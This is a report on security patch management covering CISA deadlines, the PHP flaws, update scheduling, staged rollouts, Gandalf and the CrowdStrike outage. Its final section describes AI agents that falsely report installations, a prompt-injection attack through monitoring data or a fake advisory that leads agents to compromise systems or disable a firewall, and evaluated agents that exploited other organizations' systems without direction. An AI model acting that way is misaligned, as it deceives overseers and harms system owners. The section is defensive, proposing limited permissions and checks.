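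Agencies may also have trouble finding the right row of the table. CISA says it publishes, for every CVE, the answers to every question except exposure, but VulnCheck puts the coverage at only 45.8%, which leaves agencies to judge the rest. A language model could draft those judgments, but the cheap models in the SSVC study by Al Haddad and colleagues tended to exaggerate urgency, which here could shorten a deadline from 60 days to three.

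### Three days to fix PHP

The two critical PHP flaws of October 2026 illustrate a short patching deadline. They let an attacker run code without logging in, on any PHP installation that serves web requests. On October 21, CISA told organizations to update immediately, although it had not yet seen any attacks (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*). CISA added both flaws to the KEV catalog on the evening of Monday, October 26, and ordered civilian agencies to patch them by Thursday (Greig, 2026, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*).

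The evidence of harm was still thin. Security companies had reported thousands of failed attempts, two of them had published and then retracted claims of successful attacks, and CISA's rules count attempts as exploitation. But the danger was real, because several researchers had found working attacks by Sunday. An organization that followed the 2002 advice to wait ten days would have installed the update after the federal deadline.

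Most of the internet patched more slowly than that. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 42 million PHP services and found that more than 10 million of them, about a quarter, had been patched between October 21 and October 27. Dozens of governments and businesses took their websites offline while they dealt with the problem.

### Fitting the work into the available hours

So far each update has had its own best date or deadline, but updates compete for the same staff and maintenance windows. Suppose a team has a four-hour window this Saturday and another a week later. A mail gateway update takes four hours, and each day of delay costs an expected $900. A database update takes two hours and costs $600 a day to delay. A web application update also takes two hours, costs $500 a day to delay, and must come after the database update.

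The gateway has the highest daily cost, so it comes first in a ranked list. The other two updates then wait a week, at a cost of 7 × $1,100, or $7,700. If the team instead updates the database and the application this Saturday, only the gateway waits, at a cost of 7 × $900, or $6,300.

Anyone can work this out on paper for three updates, but a team with thousands can use integer programming, a standard method for problems made up of yes-or-no choices. Here, each choice is whether to install a particular update in a particular window. The software searches for the schedule with the lowest total cost that fits the available hours and updates dependent systems in the right order. It can also keep a main server and its backup out of the same window. None of this requires machine learning, but the team has to know which systems depend on each other and how long each update takes.

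What nobody knows is how many urgent updates will arrive next week, and so how many hours to hold back. Hore, Shah and Bastian (2022), in *Deep VULMAN*, trained an agent to make that decision with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. The agent works in weekly steps:

- **State:** all the open vulnerabilities, with ratings for each one and its machine, and the staff time available.
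- **Action:** how much staff time to spend this week. An integer program then picks the vulnerabilities to fix in that time.
- **Reward:** the average importance of the vulnerabilities fixed, minus a small charge for the time used. Importance combines five equally weighted ratings: the CVSS score, how critical the machine is, how well protected it is, how relevant it is to the organization, and whether an intrusion detection system has raised an alert about it.

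A real security team makes too few weekly decisions to train such an agent, so the researchers built a simulator. They collected 98,842 vulnerability records over two years from one security operations center. The simulator drew from these records at random, averaging 40 to 600 new vulnerabilities a week, and varied the order of busy and quiet weeks.

Hore and colleagues then tested the agent on a year of real records from the same center, against two earlier methods that spread staff time evenly. The agent selected more vulnerabilities on high-value machines, web and database servers, poorly protected machines and machines with intrusion alerts. In one month they describe, it used less than an even share of staff time in the first two weeks, which left more for two busy weeks at the end.

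This is weak evidence that the agent would make an organization safer. The four measures on which it did better are also part of its reward, which does not count break-ins, outages or the vulnerabilities that stay open. The simulator also carries unused staff time over to later weeks, which a real team can do only if it has other work to swap. The published formula for the integer program is flawed too, because it maximizes the average importance of the selected vulnerabilities and sets only an upper limit on the time. Fixing only the most important vulnerability gives the highest average, since every less important one lowers it. The agent's results include many more fixes, so the software presumably followed some further rule. The test also replayed old records, so no staff worked to the agent's schedule.

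A reward that counted actual break-ins would be more meaningful but much harder to learn from. *Planning or Learning* (2026), a paper on industrial maintenance, describes the same difficulty with machines that share a repair crew. A postponed repair may not cause a failure for hundreds or thousands of steps, so the program can't easily link the failure to the decision that caused it. The paper also notes that few studies have compared learning with ordinary planning under the same conditions. Until someone makes that comparison for security updates in a working organization, an integer program with some hours held in reserve looks like the safer choice.

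### What causes delays, and how to buy time

A better schedule also won't help much if updates are waiting on something other than staff time. In *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, Dissanayake and colleagues (2022) studied 132 delayed patching tasks over four years at two healthcare organizations. The most prominent cause was coordination between the people involved, and most of the delays occurred during deployment, after the decision to install. Regulation can also add delay, and Beattie and colleagues mention US rules that require some certified medical systems to stay in a known configuration. An AI agent might save more time by following up on approvals and agreeing on restart times with each department than by putting updates in a better order, though this is a guess.

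When a team can't install an update soon enough, it can make the flaw harder to reach. In the PHP case, CISA advised taking systems offline if they couldn't be updated immediately, and said that web application firewalls, which filter out suspicious requests, might give temporary protection. In the invented example, a filter that cut the expected attack cost from $1,200 a day to $400 would change the best plan from installing at once to waiting about nine days. But attackers may find a way around the filter, so the team should keep checking the $400 estimate. Taking a website offline is more reliable, but it causes the downtime the team was trying to avoid.

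Taking a machine off the public internet while keeping it available to staff often costs less, and it can also extend the federal deadline for fixing its flaws. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* estimates that this can give an agency more time to fix 76.7% of the CVEs on a machine. In CERT/CC's table, every flaw outside the KEV catalog gets a longer deadline, so Tenable may be counting only those that can then wait for the next upgrade. The deadline for an automatable flaw that gives total control goes from three days to 60 if the flaw isn't in the catalog, but stays at three days if it is. An agency would therefore have gained no time by moving its PHP servers behind a login after October 26.

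Some systems can also load a fix while running, through live patching on Linux or hotpatching on Windows. This removes the wait for a restart, which helps most with servers that have few maintenance windows. The fix can still be faulty, so there is still reason to let others try it first. None of this helps where no fix is available. Experts told Greig's outlet, The Record, or wrote publicly that millions of websites run versions of PHP so old that their owners probably can't update them, leaving them to filter traffic, isolate the site or shut it down.

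## Rolling updates out and catching the bad ones

A staged rollout limits how many machines a faulty update can damage. Staff install the update on one group, or ring, at a time and watch for crashes, failed logins and services that don't start after a reboot. If they see problems, they pause the rollout to look for the cause, and roll back the update if it was responsible. After the last ring, a separate scan confirms which machines have the new version.

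The rings can be simple. Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management*, interviewed people who maintain computers for an Australian health service. These staff typically update desktops and laptops in rings of 10%, 30% and 60%, without testing beforehand, because they lack the resources. They try server updates in test environments first, but one manager described months in which staff had to roll back 20, 30 or 40 servers, which can mean restoring a whole virtual server each time.

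### How large a ring needs to be

If an update breaks a share *p* of machines at random, the probability of at least one failure in a ring of *n* machines is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an update that breaks 0.5% of machines, that probability is 39% in a ring of 100 and 92% in a ring of 500. Reaching 95% takes about 600 machines.

A company with 10,000 machines and a first ring of 10% would be almost certain to see such a fault. But if the update broke every machine, the company would lose 1,000 at once. Starting with about ten machines is safer, because that is enough to expose an update that breaks everything. The company can then move to a ring of several hundred to look for less common faults.

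Staff also have to tell whether an update is causing crashes, because machines crash for other reasons too. Suppose 0.5% of a company's machines crash on an ordinary day. A ring of 500 machines would average 2.5 crashes a day without an update, and about 5 with an update that crashes another 0.5%. If staff pause the rollout at six crashes, they will stop a harmless update about 4% of the time and the bad one only about 38% of the time. With a ring of 2,000 and a limit of 16 crashes, they would stop the bad one about 84% of the time. Sorting crashes by error code can help more than adding machines. If a particular error never appeared before the update, two or three machines with that error are good evidence that the update is at fault.

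The formula also assumes that the ring is a random sample of the fleet. A ring of the IT department's own laptops isn't, since those laptops are probably much alike. Suppose an update breaks all 50 machines that use an old card reader, again 0.5% of the fleet of 10,000. A ring of 500 laptops without card readers will never show the fault, however long staff watch it.

Random selection helps less as configurations get rarer. A ring of 500 machines chosen at random would miss a configuration found on only five of the 10,000 machines about 77% of the time. Listing the configurations that matter and taking two machines from each works better. With 40 configurations, a ring of 80 would catch any update that breaks every machine with one of those configurations. It would still usually miss a fault that affects one in ten machines with a given configuration, because the chance that either of the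 two machines shows it is only 19%.

### Watching the rings under a deadline

Most of the catastrophic problems in Microsoft's Azure cloud appear within an hour of an update, according to *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020). Some faults take longer because they appear only when a user does something specific, such as opening a particular folder. The paper describes one fault that took more than 32 hours to appear.

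BOD 26-04's three-day deadline leaves a little room for both kinds. Suppose a team uses rings of 10%, 30% and 60%, needs six hours to install each one, and keeps the last 12 hours for scanning and for machines it missed. That leaves 42 hours for watching, 21 after each of the first two rings. The last ring starts at hour 54, when the first has been running the update for 48 hours. A fault that takes 32 hours to appear could therefore show up before the update reaches most of the fleet.

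The health service's staff have a 48-hour limit for emergency patches, and under that limit the same plan allows only nine hours after each ring. The last ring would start when the first had run the update for just 24 hours, so the fault that takes 32 hours to show up would reach every machine.

Watching the earlier rings also leaves the last ring open to attack for more than two days. Google says an AI framework has turned security patches into working attacks with no human involved (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). A team can shorten the wait for the most exposed machines by putting them in the second ring, after a trial on a small first ring has ruled out the worst faults.

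The machines with a three-day deadline are often a handful of public web servers, too few for the ring calculation to be useful. With six servers, staff can update one while the other five carry the traffic, then compare its error rate with theirs.

### Linking a fault to the right update

In a large cloud, it can be hard to tell which update caused a fault. When Li and colleagues wrote about Azure, it had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several in one day. Microsoft built Gandalf to monitor all the rollouts and stop the bad ones.

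Gandalf first groups similar error messages to count each type of fault separately. It uses the previous 30 days of data to forecast each type's hourly count, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. For example, if a fault normally occurs 20 times an hour with a standard deviation of 5, more than 40 in an hour would count as an anomaly.

The next step is to find the rollout responsible. A fault that occurs on a machine after an update counts as a vote against that update. A fault that occurs before the update reaches the machine counts as a veto, because the update can't have caused it. With P votes and B vetoes, the score for a given time window depends on

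log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1))

With 40 votes and 3 vetoes, the fraction is 38/4, or 9.5, and its logarithm is clearly positive. With 40 votes and 35 vetoes, the fraction is 6/36 and its logarithm is negative, so the fault probably existed before the update. Gandalf adds up the scores for several windows, giving the most weight to the first hour after the update. It also checks how many of the machines with the fault developed it during that rollout, and gradually reduces the weight of older rollouts.

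Finally, a classifier decides whether the damage justifies stopping the rollout. It uses measures such as the number of machines, clusters and customers affected. Microsoft trained it on past rollouts that its engineers had judged. A fast version of the analysis covers the hour before and after each installation and reaches a decision in about five minutes. A slower version covers 30 days and takes about three hours.

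Over eight months of 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the machines that host customers' virtual machines. Its precision was 92.4%, so about one in 13 alarms was false. Li and colleagues report 100% recall, by which they mean that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, though smaller problems may have got through.

Li and colleagues report that Gandalf had 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall on the services that manage the cloud, but the recall figure looks too high. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real problems, so it caught 37 of 39 bad rollouts, a recall of about 95%. The 99.8% is probably the share of approved rollouts that were fine, since Gandalf approved about 1,160 and was wrong about two. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, so the company was testing its own system.

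One case suggests that a tool like Gandalf can help even experts. Gandalf stopped an update in an early ring because of faults in another component. The team behind the update thought the faults were unrelated and had the block lifted. Gandalf stopped the update again in the next ring, and a closer look confirmed that the update was the cause. Gandalf can also pick the wrong update. In another case, a faulty update deleted a folder, which caused no problems until a later, harmless update tried to use it. Gandalf linked the fault to the later update.

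An ordinary company couldn't easily copy Gandalf, because it analyzed more than 20 terabytes of data a day. But the company can use the same method by comparing fault counts with their usual level and checking whether each fault began before or after the update arrived.

### Choosing which PCs go first

Microsoft used machine learning to decide which home and office PCs should get a new version of Windows first. It began with a small trial in 2017 and expanded it for the April 2018 Update, which had reached over 250 million machines by June, according to Microsoft's *AI powers Windows 10 April 2018 Update rollout* (2018).

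*Using machine learning to improve the Windows 10 update experience* (Ramesh and Stephenson, 2019) describes how Microsoft rolled out a new version of Windows 10. Microsoft collected data on crashes, driver problems and automatic uninstalls from early adopters who had installed the new version. Each day it trained models on this data, mostly logistic regression or boosted trees, to estimate how likely each remaining PC was to update smoothly. The PCs likely to update smoothly got the new version next. Microsoft also searched for combinations of hardware and software that failed unusually often and held the update back from PCs that had them. In one example, a configuration failed 82% of the time, compared with about 3% overall.

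PCs that the model selected had fewer than half as many automatic uninstalls as others and half as many crashes of the Windows core. A gap is expected, because the model selected PCs that were unlikely to have problems, and it doesn't show that fewer PCs failed overall. Suppose 900 of 1,000 PCs fail 1% of the time and the other 100 fail 20% of the time. If the 900 go first, their failure rate is about a third of the overall 2.9%, but there are still 29 failures in total unless someone fixes the problem before the last 100 get the update. The benefit comes from finding the problem configurations and holding the update back from them, and Ramesh and Stephenson don't say how many failures this avoided.

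Microsoft's method of updating the healthiest PCs first was for new versions of Windows, which can wait. With a security update, the PCs updated last stay open to attack in the meantime. The healthiest PCs are also the least likely to reveal a fault, so starting with them is a poor test. Microsoft had early adopters to reveal faults, but a company running its own rollout would need a varied mix of PCs in its first ring.

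More recent products give administrators more direct control. In late 2025 Microsoft announced an update readiness feature for Windows Autopatch, its service for automating updates. The feature includes automated checks, alerts and guided repairs. Petri's *Ignite 2025* reports that Intune, Microsoft's device management service, would also get maintenance windows and a way to pause and resume updates, expected in January 2026.

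### The update that skipped the rings

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a file that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organizations that run critical services.

The file contained new patterns for Falcon, CrowdStrike's program for detecting attacks, so it wasn't a security update in the sense used here. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for this type of pattern had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Until that day, every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never needed to look up the missing value. One of the new patterns required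 a specific value there. Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, and because part of Falcon runs inside the Windows core, Windows crashed.

Several checks could have found the mismatch but didn't. CrowdStrike's tests also used a wildcard in the last field. The program that checked new files was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values, so it approved the file. Four earlier sets of patterns had worked without trouble, which made CrowdStrike more confident in a process that had never tested the faulty part.

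A small ring would almost certainly have caught the fault, because the fault didn't depend on a rare configuration. It affected Windows machines with Falcon 7.11 or later as soon as they received the file and Windows sent a certain kind of routine notification. If CrowdStrike had stopped after sending the file to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have gone down. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). This protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but Microsoft had to publish manual repair instructions for those that had already crashed.

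CrowdStrike already staged new versions of the Falcon program, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Pattern files went out separately, so those precautions didn't apply to them. CrowdStrike has since added rings for pattern files and lets customers choose when and where to install them. An organization that relies on staged rollouts should ask its suppliers which files still bypass the rings.

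### What administrators want to automate

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 17 people at three organizations in late 2021. Of about 1,800 servers, tools updated 1,200 automatically. Staff supervised the process on 200 and updated the other 400 by hand. Some of those 400 supported work that nobody could interrupt, so a person had to ask whether a restart was possible and accept a refusal.

The people interviewed wanted more help preparing and verifying updates. They read long release notes to find settings that had to change before an installation, and one exported details of 1,800 servers to a 27-column spreadsheet every month to find maintenance windows. They asked for a single view of all schedules, warnings about systems that depend on each other, clear error messages and near-real-time reports. Several said they often neglected verification because it took so much work.

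They wanted to keep control of emergency updates, systems their makers no longer support, and negotiations over downtime. One manager called finding an outage window "a purely human-driven process." That counts against using an AI agent to agree on restart times with each department, though none of them had worked with today's agents. Language models now seem well suited to reading release notes, which was one of the main requests.

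### Agents that recommend or install updates

Microsoft's Vulnerability Remediation Agent for Intune recommends fixes but doesn't install them. It takes data on vulnerable devices from Microsoft Defender, ranks the vulnerabilities by factors such as CVSS score and number of devices, and writes instructions for fixing them. An administrator decides whether to follow the instructions and makes any changes in Intune. Microsoft's *Vulnerability Remediation Agent* lists only read permissions for the agent. MSEndpointMgr's *Security Copilot agents in the Intune admin center* (2026) described Intune's agents as being in "very early days" in March, and this one was still in public preview in May 2026.

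According to Microsoft's *Use the Vulnerability Remediation Agent*, the agent recommends an expedited Windows update when a flaw scores 9.0 or more on CVSS. A flaw like the one in Outlook, which scored 6.5, would not qualify even though attackers were already using it. Staff should check the agent's list against the KEV catalog and EPSS before following it.

Automox, which sells device management software, released an update in July 2026 that lets AI agents create policies for installing patches by severity, according to IT Business Net's *UPDATE Automox MCP Server 2.2 Brings Visual Review* (2026). The release also includes a visual review feature. Review is especially important for policies because a mistake in one can affect every later update it covers.

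*SHIELDS* (2026) describes a research system that goes further, although it changes security settings rather than installing updates. One agent can run commands and edit files on a live machine, and has up to three attempts at each problem. A second agent reviews the proposed fix. A third considers whether the fix could interrupt a service, and recommends approving it, rolling it back or investigating. The same design could work for updates, but the reviewers are also language models and may make the same mistakes as the first agent.

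No one appears to have published an independent test of an AI agent that installs security updates across an organization's machines. Evidence is limited even for the related task of writing fixes. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, finds that claims about agents checking their own patches rest mostly on developers' reports. A useful test would count the machines an agent missed, the outages it caused and the bad updates it stopped, and compare those numbers with the results of staff using ordinary tools.

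### Failures to check for

An agent can't update a machine that isn't in its inventory. One interviewee said the best they had was "a list of servers that may or may not be up to date." Microsoft's agent leaves Windows Server machines out of its counts, so a company that relied on it alone would overlook many of its most important systems. Comparing the inventory with login records or network logs is a simple way to find missing machines.

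An agent may also report an installation that never happened, for example by treating an accepted command as a finished installation. Similarly, "Mark as applied" in Microsoft's tool only records an administrator's statement that the work is complete, without changing anything on the device. A separate scanner should therefore check the installed version after the restart. Scanners make mistakes too, and interviewees described incomplete scans and reports that listed a patch as missing when a newer one had replaced it. If the scanner's result differs from the agent's report, someone should check the machine.

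Attackers can also plant instructions in the text an agent reads. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which requests left misleading text in monitoring data, leading agents that manage IT systems to compromise those systems. Filtering the data blocked the attack without affecting normal work. Attackers could similarly use a fake advisory to get an agent to turn off a firewall before installing a fix. A sensible precaution is to let the agent take only facts such as product names and version numbers from an advisory, and to have the installation software accept only packages signed by the maker.

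The damage from any of these failures depends on the agent's permissions. Written instructions do not reliably limit what an agent does. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating found and exploited unknown flaws in other organizations' systems without human direction, according to *SoK*. An agent that only recommends updates needs just read access. An agent that installs them should use an account that can reach only the current ring, install only approved packages and not extend its own access. A person can then approve each move to the next ring. With 20 updates a month and three rings, that is at most 60 approvals a month, few enough for someone to check the results each time.
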